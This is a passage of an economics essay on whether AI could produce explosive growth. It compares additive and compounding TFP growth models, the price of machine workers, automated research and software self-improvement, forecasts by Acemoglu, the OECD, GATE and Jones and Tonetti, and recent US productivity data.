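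People also don't stay essential forever if TFP grows in constant steps. Trammell and Korinek point out that if a machine that can do everything a worker does has a fixed price, however high, rising wages will eventually make it worth building. In their model, this happens once capital per worker exceeds α/(1−α) times the machine's price. The United States had about $390,000 of capital per worker in 2019, by Erdil and Besiroglu's figures. With α = 0.3, a $900,000 machine would therefore already be worth building, if it wore out no faster than other equipment. A $5 million machine would be worth building after about 255 years of constant TFP steps, or 133 years of compound growth at 0.9%. Fast growth requires a much lower price, because the machines must produce enough to replace themselves and still leave a large surplus.

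### Machines do the work and TFP still rises by b

If machines can do every job in production, they no longer run short of workers, and doubling the number of machines doubles output:

Y = A K

K now includes the machines that replace workers, and A is output per unit of capital. If people invest a share s of output, capital grows at the rate sA − δ. Output grows slightly faster, at

sA − δ + b/A

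because A is rising too. Each step in A permanently raises the growth rate of capital by s b. Solving for capital gives

K(t) = K(0) exp[(sA(0) − δ) t + s b t²/2]

The t² term makes growth faster than exponential, but capital and output remain finite at every date. If A compounds instead, the growth rate grows exponentially, which Trammell and Korinek call double-exponential growth.

Suppose people invest 25% of output, 5% of capital wears out each year and A starts at 0.33:

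| Years later | Growth with constant steps | Growth with A compounding at 0.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| 50 | 7.6% | 8.8% |
| 100 | 11.1% | 16.1% |
| 160 | 15.5% | 30.5% |
| 360 | 30.2% | above 200% |

Constant steps therefore delay explosive growth by about 200 years in this example but don't prevent it, even though TFP growth falls from 0.9% to 0.2% over the 360 years. The additive model usually implies slowing growth, but here its constant steps make economic growth speed up.

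This result is fragile, because it assumes that machines are the only input. Trammell and Korinek put the share of natural resources in output at under 5%. With a share of exactly 5%, the production function becomes

Y = A K^0.95 T^0.05

where T is the fixed amount of land and other resources. In the long run output now grows 20 times as fast as A. If A compounds at 0.9%, growth climbs towards 18% a year. If A rises in constant steps, that long-run rate keeps falling, to 9% by the time A has doubled. Starting from the same values as before, growth rises from 4% to a peak of about 7% after roughly 150 years and then declines towards zero. So in a fully automated economy with slow capital accumulation, it matters a great deal whether TFP growth is additive, and even a small land share is enough to make explosive growth impossible.

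### The price of a machine worker

The slow start in these examples comes from A = 0.33, a ratio that describes today's economy, where capital works alongside people. If a machine worker costs far less than the output it adds, a fully automated economy produces much more per dollar of capital.

Erdil and Besiroglu calculated how cheap machine workers would have to be for explosive growth with no technological progress at all. They took American output, workers and capital in 2019 and worked out the level of TFP. They then held TFP constant and let companies buy AI workers at a price of c dollars each. Labour has an exponent of 0.7 in their production function, so it is best to hold 70% of all capital as AI workers. Output per dollar of capital is then proportional to c^(−0.7):

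| Price of one AI worker | Yearly output per dollar of capital | Growth if people save 20%, ignoring wear |
|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | $0.30 | 6% |
| $15,000 | $1.51 | 30% |
| $1,500 | $7.59 | 152% |

A value of 0.33 corresponds to a price of about $130,000, so the earlier example assumed rather expensive machine workers.

Erdil and Besiroglu's own estimate was $15,000 for enough chips to match a human brain. It uses 2023 chip prices and Joseph Carlsmith's best guess that the brain does about 10^15 computations per second, and it assumes software that uses computation as efficiently as the brain does. Carlsmith's higher estimate of 10^16 raises the price to $150,000, and at that price they think explosive growth is unlikely. But the price of computation was halving about every two and a half years, and at that pace it falls tenfold in a little over eight years. They left out the cost of robot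 bodies, which many jobs would need.

Wear is a bigger problem than Erdil and Besiroglu's summary suggests. The chip cost calculation assumes that a chip lasts three years. If a third of the AI workforce wears out every year, growth at a saving rate of 20% drops from 30% to below 10%. They reply that saving 40%, as some East Asian countries have done, would restore the faster growth. Cheaper or longer-lasting chips would too.

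The shape of TFP growth has no effect on this argument, whatever the right price is, because TFP doesn't grow in it. Cheaper chips can be counted as more capital for the same money rather than as higher TFP. Land also matters much less when growth starts out fast. With output of $1.51 per dollar of capital, a saving rate of 25% and wear of only 5%, capital at first grows by 33% a year. With a land share of 5%, it still grows by 25% a year once the capital stock has grown a hundredfold.

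A different weakness of the calculation is that additional AI workers, unlike additional people, don't consume the extra output. If the number of AI workers doubles, the same people have to consume twice as much each, without any new kinds of goods. Erdil and Besiroglu see "some kernel of truth" in this objection and think it would make explosive growth significantly harder if AI could not speed up research. They answer, much as Davidson did, that most people could consume far more of what the rich already buy.

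### Machines do the research as well

Now let capital take over research too. With φ = 0, the step in TFP depends only on the amount of capital at work:

dA/dt = c K^λ

The constant c includes the share of capital that goes into research. The step, b, is no longer fixed. It grows λ times as fast as capital, and capital grows at sA − δ, so

db/dt = λ (sA − δ) b

Since b is dA/dt, we can integrate both sides over time:

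dA/dt = b(0) + λ [s (A² − A(0)²)/2 − δ (A − A(0))]

Once A is large, the squared term dominates and the equation becomes

dA/dt ≈ (λs/2) A²

This is Roodman's equation with B = 1, so A and output both become infinite at a finite date. They do so for any λ above zero, even though existing technology does not help researchers. Linear growth in the past, with φ = 0, is therefore compatible with even this extreme growth in the future.

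The next table uses the same numbers as the example without automated research, including a first step of 0.9%.

| λ | Growth passes 30% after | Output becomes infinite after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 357 years | never |
| 0.1 | 155 years | 222 years |
| 0.29 | 93 years | 119 years |
| 1 | 45 years | 55 years |

If productivity growth responds even weakly to research effort, the wait falls by more than half. The dates mean little because they assume expensive machine workers.

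Making φ negative doesn't prevent the explosion in this model. The leading term becomes λs A²/(2−φ), which is a bit less than half as large at φ = −2.4 as at φ = 0, but the power of A is still two. Trammell and Korinek state more generally that if machines fully replace people in both production and research, output becomes infinite in finite time however quickly ideas get harder to find.

Land makes an explosion harder. Growth then accelerates under the same condition as in Kremer's model, with machines in place of extra people: λ/(1−φ) must exceed land's share of output. If α now stands for the combined exponent on everything the economy can build more of, including machine workers, this means

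λ/(1−φ) + α > 1

Both surveys arrive at this condition. Erdil and Besiroglu take a value of 0.32 for the first term from Bloom and colleagues, so α must exceed 0.68. If land's share of output is 5% and everything else is automated, α is 0.95, which easily meets the condition.

The condition depends on λ and φ only through the ratio λ/(1−φ). This ratio is about the same whether heavy duplication of research or strong fishing out explains the past. People who disagree about the explanation should therefore agree on whether growth would accelerate after full automation, though not on how fast.

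If machines take over only research and people remain essential in production, α stays at about 0.3 and the sum is roughly 0.6, so the loop is too weak to produce explosive growth. Trammell and Korinek calculate that, at a ratio of one third and in their units, automating research would raise long-run growth from one third to one half of the population growth rate. Growth could be much faster for a while as more computing power went into research. They think this phase might last long enough for AI researchers to work out how to automate production too.

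### Limits on the speed of research

All of this assumes that research effort can raise the step without limit. In some models there is a limit. Experiments may have to be run one after another, so beyond a certain point more researchers add nothing. Trammell and Korinek discuss a model in which the growth rate of technology has a ceiling of this kind. The additive counterpart is a ceiling on b. Once research reaches that ceiling, TFP again rises in constant but larger steps. With a ceiling of ten times the present step, growth in the example without land would pass 30% after about 33 years instead of 357, and output would stay finite.

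Incentives could also create a ceiling. A company pays for research because it expects to profit from an invention until somebody else makes a better one. If automated laboratories replaced every invention within a month, few companies would pay for new ones. Trammell and Korinek note that some models of this type already assume that capital does the research, and still predict steady growth. The argument is weaker where governments pay for research, or where a company can use its own discoveries before anyone copies them.

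Erdil and Besiroglu considered a related objection, that research might be harder than expected and TFP might stagnate. They put the chance that this would block explosive growth at 1 to 10%, because cheap machine workers could produce such growth without TFP progress. The same argument is the best reply to the claim that linear TFP growth rules out explosive growth.

Erdil and Besiroglu rated none of the nine objections to explosive growth above "unlikely" to succeed, which for them means a 10 to 33% chance. If the objections were independent, the middle of each objection's range would leave about a one in four chance that all nine fail. Erdil and Besiroglu nevertheless put explosive growth this century at about even odds, given AI that can do most or all tasks, and called estimates below 20% unreasonably low. They expect the objections to be correlated, since AI that can get around one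 obstacle can probably get around others. This is plausible for technical obstacles but less so for regulation, which might become stricter as AI becomes more capable.

### Software that improves itself

The loops so far run through factories, which have to build the machines. A faster loop might need no new hardware. Let S be software efficiency, the amount of useful work that AI does per computation, and let H be a fixed stock of chips. The number of AI researchers is then proportional to S × H, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many of them. The idea production function becomes

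dS/dt = c (S H)^λ S^φ

With H fixed, dS/dt is proportional to S^(λ+φ), so efficiency S reaches infinity at a finite date if λ + φ is above 1. When φ = 0, λ alone would have to exceed 1. Duplication of research pushes λ below 1, so linear technology of this kind would not explode.

Each doubling of S takes 2^(1−λ−φ) times as long as the one before. If λ is 0.5 and φ is 0, each doubling takes 41% longer than the last. If λ + φ is 1.2, each takes 13% less time, so if the first doubling takes a year, S doubles infinitely many times in less than eight years.

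The condition λ + φ > 1 is the same as λ/(1−φ) > 1. Economists call this ratio the returns to research, r. When growth is steady, r equals the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. It is about 0.25 to 0.32 for TFP. For computer chips, r is about 5, according to Trammell and Korinek, because the number of researchers grew only a fifth as fast as chip performance.

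For AI software they cite Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who found in 2025 that the computation needed to reach a given capability had roughly halved every year. The number of AI researchers had grown a little more slowly than software efficiency, which puts r slightly above 1. On this estimate software progress could become explosive on existing chips, but r is so close to 1 that the result depends heavily on how one measures research effort.

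Erdil and colleagues explain why it is so hard to measure. Software research needs computers for experiments as well as researchers, and it borrows ideas from neighbouring fields. The chess program Stockfish, for example, suddenly became much more efficient in 2020 when its developers added neural networks, a method that came largely from outside chess. In a young field, the number of people working on the specific problem also grows much faster than the number in the wider field, and it is rarely obvious which number to use.

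A made-up example shows how much experiments could matter. If efficiency doubles every year while the number of researchers grows by 50%, r is 1.7. If computing power for experiments also triples every year and matters as much as the researchers do, effective research effort grows by about 112% a year, and r falls to 0.92. With a fixed stock of chips, the computing power for experiments would stop growing. Only half of the research input would then benefit from better software, so the relevant figure would be half that, or 0.46, far below the level needed for an explosion.

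AI could also improve the chips. If r_S is the returns to research in software and r_H the returns in chip design, and better versions of both enlarge the AI research workforce in proportion, growth accelerates when

r_S + r_H > 1

Software returns of 0.7 would then be enough if chip returns were above 0.3, and the usual estimate for chips is far higher. But a new chip design helps only after factories make the chips, so this loop is slower than the software loop. In *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (2025), Davidson, Basil Halperin, Tom Houlden and Anton Korinek use a more general condition that covers improvements in both software and chips.

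The evidence for linear TFP growth has little bearing on this, since TFP can rise linearly while chips and software improve exponentially. An explosion in software would also leave TFP growth unchanged at first. Its effect on the wider economy would depend on how strongly TFP responds to a much larger number of researchers.

### Inferring φ from a straight line

Jones and colleagues infer from linear growth that φ is close to zero, but the value of φ that fits linear growth depends on how research effort has changed.

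The step is c R^λ A^φ. It stays constant if

λ × growth of R + φ × growth of A = 0

which gives

φ = −λ × (growth of R) / (growth of A)

For a constant percentage growth rate, the same calculation gives a φ that is higher by exactly 1. Between 1948 and 2014, on the data of Bloom and colleagues, American research effort grew by 5.15% a year and TFP by 1.41%, so the ratio is 3.65:

| λ | φ if TFP rose by constant steps | φ if TFP grew by a constant percentage |
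|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.25 | −0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | −1.8 | −0.8 |
| 1 | −3.7 | −2.7 |

So φ is zero only if research effort makes no difference or if true effort has hardly grown. Otherwise, linear TFP growth means φ is negative. Jones and colleagues partly accept this. They note that estimates of φ from research data are unstable, and concede in their conclusion that additive growth does not solve the puzzle of falling research productivity, which concerns the idea production function rather than the path of TFP.

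Erdil and colleagues tried to estimate both exponents from the same data. Their best fit is λ = 1.33 and φ = −4.4. At that λ, constant steps would require φ = −4.9, so the fitted equation comes close to producing a straight line, by combining a strong effect of research with rapidly growing difficulty. But the standard errors are large, about 0.8 for λ and 2.5 for φ, because research effort and TFP both rose so steadily (their correlation is 0.974) that 67 years of data separate the two exponents about as well as three independent observations would. The data also don't rule out a λ of zero (p = 0.13).

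Erdil and Besiroglu instead take λ = 0.2 and φ = 0.8 from two reviews of published estimates. Given the growth in research effort since 1948, these values imply that the yearly step in American TFP should have roughly quadrupled by 2014. The step hardly changed, so the two values can't both be right for the American economy as a whole, unless the research data greatly overstate the growth of effort. Linear TFP growth therefore helps rule out such combinations, though it doesn't determine a single value of φ.

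### Why the steps may depend on people

If λ is above zero, b has stayed about the same since the war only because the growing number of researchers has roughly offset the growing difficulty of research. In that case, AI could make the steps larger by multiplying research effort.

The size of the effect depends on λ. Trammell and Korinek estimate that Nvidia's chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world, if the software were as capable and efficient as the human brain. The computing power of these chips has been doubling every ten months. The table assumes that all of this computing power goes into research from now on and keeps doubling at that rate, while the number of human researchers stays the same. It shows TFP as a multiple of its present level for pairs of exponents that would each have produced constant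 steps since 1948.

| Exponents | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0, φ = 0 | 1.05 | 1.09 |
| λ = 0.29, φ = −1.06 | 1.09 | 1.33 |
| λ = 1, φ = −3.65 | 1.37 | 3.15 |

The three rows describe the same past but very different futures. In the first row, billions of AI researchers would have no effect on TFP. In the last row, TFP more than triples despite by far the most severe fishing out, because research responds so strongly to extra effort. TFP growth in that row would eventually approach 20% a year, about the rate that explosive growth requires when people are still essential in production.

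The ten-year figures require more than a 4,000-fold increase in computing power. Spending on information-processing equipment is already close to 2% of American output, so it could rise only about 50-fold before it equaled the entire economy. Most of the increase would have to come from better chips or better software. The five-year scenario is less extreme, but it still assumes that people use the chips only for research.

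Exponents estimated from human research may also be wrong for AI. Benjamin Jones has argued that innovation gets harder partly because each generation starts from nothing and has to learn more before it can contribute. An AI system, however, can be trained once and copied. Trammell and Korinek add that people can hold only a few ideas in mind at once, so they may miss useful combinations that a larger system would find, and that one large system may waste less effort than many separate researchers. These differences would raise φ and λ. But they also warn that research may depend on information from ordinary economic activity, such as how a new machine performs in use. That information grows with the economy, not with the number of AI researchers, so it could keep the steps small even if the researchers were excellent.

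## 2025 and 2026: AI growth forecasts and productivity data measured in steps

Economists and AI researchers usually forecast growth rates, which don't directly show how much TFP would have to rise each year. American TFP is now near 3, if its 1947 level is 1. In Fernald's data, with education included, its average post-war step (the amount it rises in a year) is 0.0276, or 0.92% of today's level. An extra percentage point of TFP growth would add about 0.03 a year, roughly doubling the step.

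Most forecasts concern output per hour or income per person. As long as people remain essential and capital keeps pace with output, TFP has to grow 0.7 times as fast:

step = 0.7 × growth of income per person × level of TFP

Today's step supports income growth of about 1.3% a year. A step four times as large, matching the jump of the 1930s, would support about 5%. Sustaining 30% growth, which needs TFP growth of 21% a year, would require a step 23 times today's size at first, about 60 times after five years and 150 times after ten.

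These multiples assume that capital has caught up. In the first year of a boom, capital would lag, and TFP would have to make up the difference. If capital grew by only 3% that year, 30% growth would require a TFP step 32 times as large as today's.

### Low, middle and high forecasts

Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) gives the lowest well-known estimate. He assumed that over ten years AI would affect tasks worth about 4.6% of the economy and cut their cost by about 14%. Multiplying the two gives a total rise in TFP of at most 0.66%. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, used a similar method in 2025 and estimated a productivity gain of 1.5% by 2035. In the OECD paper *Miracle or Myth?* (2024), Filippucci, Gal and Schief estimated that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points to annual TFP growth, partly because they expect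 companies to use AI more widely than Acemoglu does.

All three estimates model automation task by task instead of extending a trend. But their lists of tasks that AI can do are based on studies of 2023 language models. AI systems can do far more now, so the low estimates are probably out of date about what AI can do, even if they are right about how slowly companies change.

Jason Furman, a former chair of the Council of Economic Advisers, told the Chinese news outlet Yicai that he expects growth in output per hour to rise from 1.5% to about 2.5% a year, not to the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley hope for (Feng, *Has AI Really Raised Productivity?*, 2026). His forecast is a judgement that starts from the recent trend.

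Charles Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, model the automation of both production and research under a wide range of scenarios. According to Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), they find that output would be 4% higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. In their fastest scenario, where everything improves as quickly as computer chips have, growth reaches 13% by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026).

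The highest forecasts here come from GATE, a model of AI automation that the research organisation Epoch AI released in 2025. Potlogea and Ho report that in GATE's default version, growth can pass 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, and can pass 30% a year when AI has automated 50 to 70% of them.

The table converts these forecasts into steps at today's level of TFP, on the assumption that people remain essential.

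| Forecast | Method | Prediction | Step, as a multiple of today's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Automation by task | TFP at most 0.66% higher after ten years | 1.1 |
| Penn Wharton | Automation by task | Productivity 1.5% higher by 2035 | 1.2 |
| Jones and Tonetti, slower scenario | Automation with bottlenecks | Output 4% higher by 2040 | 1.2 |
| OECD | Automation by task | TFP growth 0.25 to 0.6 points higher | 1.3 to 1.7 |
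| Furman | Judgement from the recent trend | Output per hour grows by 2.5% a year | 1.9 |
| GATE with extra obstacles | Automation with AI investment | 12% growth at 40% of tasks | 9 |
| Jones and Tonetti, fastest scenario | Automation with bottlenecks | 13% growth by 2040 | 10 |
| GATE, default | Automation with AI investment | 30% growth at 50 to 70% of tasks | 23 |

The first five forecasts require a smaller jump than the one in the 1930s, and the last three require a jump more than twice as large. *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, accepts Philippon's argument and predicts that AI will make the linear step larger, but not enough for sustained growth of 30%. It also predicts that the economy will settle at a permanently higher growth rate, which does not follow from a larger linear step. If the step doubled and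 then stayed constant, TFP growth would start at 1.8% and fall back to today's 0.9% after about 54 years.

### When fast growth needs no larger step

The last column of the table fits GATE poorly because the model has no TFP growth. Output in GATE grows because AI systems add to the workforce. In fully automated economies, growth can also speed up this way while TFP rises in constant steps.

The weight statisticians give to capital would determine whether official statistics showed larger steps in such an economy. Suppose AI workers count as capital, output and capital both grow by 30% a year, and human hours stay the same. The Bergeaud series gives capital a fixed weight of 0.3, so measured TFP would grow by 30 − 9, or 21%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) uses actual income shares. If capital earned 95% of all income, the BLS method would give TFP growth of only 1.5%. The additive model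 would fail badly in the first dataset and still look reasonable in the second, although both describe the same economy.

### Why the slowest tasks set the pace

Computers have already improved enormously without making growth explosive. A desktop computer has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, according to a Charles Jones essay discussed in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026). Yet American growth stayed near 2% a year.

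Jones explains this with weak links. In 1986 the failure of a rubber seal destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, however good its other parts were. Production often works similarly, since a company that designs its product in seconds still has to obtain materials, check quality and deliver on time. Benjamin Jones's objection to Davidson's forecast rests on the same idea.

A small model shows how tight the constraint is. Suppose that a 1% change in the relative cost of two tasks shifts their relative use by only 0.5%. Let s be the share of spending on tasks that AI can do, and x the amount of those tasks relative to today. If nothing else changes, output relative to today is

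Y = 1 / (s/x + 1 − s)

As x grows without limit, s/x approaches 0 and output approaches 1/(1−s). If the people who used to do those tasks move to the remaining ones, output rises by the same factor again.

| Share of tasks that AI does in unlimited amounts | Output, if nobody changes jobs | Output, if the freed workers move |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| 10% | 1.11 | 1.23 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
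| 90% | 10 | 100 |

If software accounts for 2% of spending, an infinite amount of free software would make the economy only about 2% richer. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) argues that growth will accelerate only once AI has automated the vast majority of the weak links, the tasks that limit total output. He adds that the risks may arrive sooner than the benefits, because a person who misuses AI needs to break only one link, such as the financial system.

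Spending also moves away from whatever becomes cheap. In FAI's example, a pizzeria keeps getting more productive until people have had enough pizza and buy hamburgers instead, and ideas for making pizza don't necessarily help with hamburgers. Economists call the effect on growth Baumol's cost disease. Suppose that tasks accounting for 20% of spending improve by 20% a year and all the others by 1%, so that total growth starts at 4.8%. Under the same assumption about substitution as before, the fast tasks' share of spending falls to about 9% after ten years and 4% after twenty, so growth falls to 2.7% and then 1.7%. The growth rate declines even though every technology improves exponentially. Bottlenecks could explain part of the slowdown that the additive model describes, although here growth would level off at 1% instead of approaching zero.

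Automation counteracts this decline by moving tasks from slow workers to fast machines. Jones and Tonetti estimate that, within a given task, capital productivity has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than labour productivity. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk they gave in February, puts automation's share of past economic growth at around half. Their paper is still preliminary. In an earlier abstract, published in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), the gap in productivity growth was at least 5 points, though on a somewhat different comparison. The results also depend on the assumption, highlighted in their slides *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), that the tasks companies automate next are, on average, those with the highest labour costs.

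If automation accounts for half of past growth, the step in productivity would grow only if AI automated tasks faster than earlier machines did.

### How fast would automation have to go?

By a rough estimate from the small model, 30% growth requires companies to automate about 12% of the remaining human tasks every year, or 73% of today's tasks within ten years, if freed workers move to other tasks and machines cost almost nothing. Income growth of 1.3% requires them to automate only about 0.6% a year. Explosive growth is therefore possible despite weak links, but only if automation becomes about 20 times as fast.

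Bayesian Investor's reply to Jones and Tonetti is mostly about the speed of automation. The blogger found much of a talk by Charles Jones sensible, but expects growth of at least 30% by 2040 because automation will come earlier than Jones assumes. Coey attributes the disagreement to bottlenecks, which economists consider a much more serious constraint than AI researchers do.

Potlogea and Ho included bottlenecks and found that they slowed growth less than expected. GATE's default setting makes tasks only slightly easier to substitute than in the small model: the mix of tasks shifts by about 0.6% for each 1% change in their relative cost. Even with much tighter bottlenecks, growth usually still accelerated greatly. The researchers then added three more obstacles: AI developers captured only part of the benefit of their research, investors feared that AI might never automate more than 30% of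 tasks, and workers who lost their tasks could not move to others. Growth was still 12%, about as fast as in the East Asian economies at their peak, when AI had automated 40% of tasks, and it became explosive around full automation.

GATE's predictions about investment are a reason for caution. In the model, the optimal investment in AI in 2025 was $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output, whereas the largest commitment that Potlogea and Ho mention is $500 billion. They argue that the potential gains could justify the larger sum, since workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year and AI could capture much of that. But the first two obstacles together reduce optimal investment only to about 15% of world output, so something else must be holding investors back. It could be regulation, the cost of robots or conservatism, and Potlogea and Ho say they don't know which.

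GATE also predicted growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves call extremely unlikely, so its dates deserve little weight. Its more useful result is that growth can accelerate well before AI does everything, though how long before depends on how easily other tasks can replace the ones AI can't yet do. Potlogea and Ho conclude that confident sceptics and confident believers are both probably wrong.

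### Have the steps grown?

American output per hour has recently grown faster than it did in the 2010s. It was 2.4% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026). It has risen by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle and 2.2% since 1947. If capital kept pace with output, growth of 2.3% would require TFP steps about 1.75 times as large as the post-war average.

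The latest figures can still change considerably. BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026) gave an earlier estimate for the same year that was 0.3 percentage points lower. Statisticians also raised their estimate of annualised growth in the third quarter from 3.6% to 4.9%.

TFP has grown much more slowly than output per hour. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates that TFP in private business outside farming rose by 1.5% in 2024 and 0.8% in 2025. The next table converts average growth rates into steps, with TFP set to 100 in 1990.

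| Period | TFP growth per year | Average yearly step |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–2000 | 0.9% | 0.9 |
| 2000–2007 | 1.3% | 1.5 |
| 2007–2019 | 0.6% | 0.7 |
| 2019–2025 | 1.0% | 1.3 |

Recent steps are almost 80% larger than those of 2007 to 2019, but that was an unusually weak period. They are only about a quarter larger than the average since 1990, and smaller than those of 2000 to 2007. These figures exclude gains from education, which Philippon's include. Adding back the contribution of a more skilled workforce raises TFP growth in 2025 from 0.8% to 1.2%. That is a step of about 0.036 on his scale, 30% above the post-war average, but one year's figure means little.

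Output per hour rose by 2.2% in 2025, and much of that growth came from investment. More capital per hour contributed 0.9 points, TFP 0.8 and a more skilled workforce 0.4. We would expect this when companies build data centres before they have learned to use them well, but we would see the same pattern if the data centres never paid off.

The most recent TFP data are weaker still. In the San Francisco Fed's quarterly series, TFP grew 1.1% over the year to the second quarter of 2026, but it fell 0.4% after adjusting for companies' more intensive use of machines and staff. Adjusted TFP fell at an annual rate of more than 2% in each of the first two quarters of 2026. Technology probably did not get worse that quickly, so these numbers mainly show how noisy the series is, and they don't show a larger step.

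We also can't assume that AI caused the recovery since 2019. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that AI has had only a small effect on total productivity so far. They think the pickup probably reflects causes that predate generative AI, and note that most companies use AI little or not at all. Furman estimates that AI has added a total of about 0.5 percentage points to growth since 2019. Spread over six or seven years, that would make the TFP step only about 6% larger.

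The effects may be much larger in some industries. FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that since generative AI arrived, productivity in that sector has grown much faster than usual and much faster than in the whole economy. Both sides of the debate would expect this, because AI should help first where the work is already digital. The sector's growth doesn't show whether other industries will follow or hold back overall growth.

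### Comparing today with the 1990s

The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) estimates the probability that the United States has entered a period of high productivity growth. Its model assumes that growth switches between high and low rates, each of which lasts for years. At the end of 2025, the probability of being in the high state was 57% based on output per hour, but only 21% based on TFP.

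A similar gap opened in about mid-1996, when output per hour began to grow faster than TFP. It became clear only later that both had entered a boom. When the researchers ran their model on data that ended in 1997, both probabilities were rising but neither was decisive, and output per hour gave the more optimistic reading. They take this as a reason for cautious optimism today. But it is only one precedent, and we remember it because a boom followed.

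Even a repeat of the 1990s boom would be small compared with the high forecasts. According to the San Francisco Fed's *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (2026), output per hour grew by 3.3% a year from 1996 to 2004, compared with 2.5% from 2023 to mid-2026. Sustained growth of 3.3% would need a TFP step 2.5 times today's. The 1990s boom lasted less than ten years and left no clear break in the steps.

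### How long a larger step takes to show up

We can estimate how many years of data it would take to notice a larger step. Each yearly change in TFP equals the step b plus a random shock with standard deviation σ. The average of n yearly changes has a standard error of σ/√n. If the step rises by Δb, the rise equals two standard errors when

n = (2σ/Δb)²

Jones and colleagues estimate σ at 0.069 and the recent step at about 0.07, with TFP set to 1 in 1890. If the step doubles, Δb is 0.07 and n is (0.138/0.07)², or about 4 years. If the step rises by a quarter, Δb is 0.0175 and n is about 62 years.

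| Rise in the step | Forecast of similar size | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | Acemoglu | about 800 |
| 25% | OECD, low end | about 60 |
| 65% | OECD, high end | 9 |
| 100% | Furman | 4 |
| 300% | A repeat of the 1930s | less than 1 |

Acemoglu's forecast covers only ten years, so aggregate TFP data could never confirm it. Economists would have to study companies and industries instead.

These waiting times are optimistic, because at two standard errors random shocks still hide the larger step half the time. To be about 98% sure of seeing it, we would need four times as many years, or 16 for a doubling. The noise may also be larger. With Philippon's earlier figure of 0.11 for post-war variation, a doubling would take 10 years to detect and a rise of a quarter about 160.

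The formula also assumes that we know the old step exactly. If we estimate it from 75 years of equally noisy data, the time needed to detect a doubling of the step hardly changes, but the time needed to detect a 25% rise grows to more than 350 years. In practice, we could never attribute such a small rise to AI from these data alone, because the step also drifts, typically by that much within about 12 years in Jones and colleagues' model.

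BLS data in FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* series show TFP growth of 3.9% in 2021, −1.1% in 2022, 1.6% in 2023, 1.5% in 2024 and 0.8% in 2025. An unchanged step would give growth of about 0.9%, the average since 1987, and a doubled step about 1.8%. Growth averaged 1.3% over the last three years, almost exactly halfway between the two. With Jones and colleagues' σ, the standard error of a three-year average is about half a percentage point, so the data are consistent with either step size.

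A step 23 times as large would be obvious in the data, because it would add about 1.5 to TFP in its first year, more than 20 times the usual shock.
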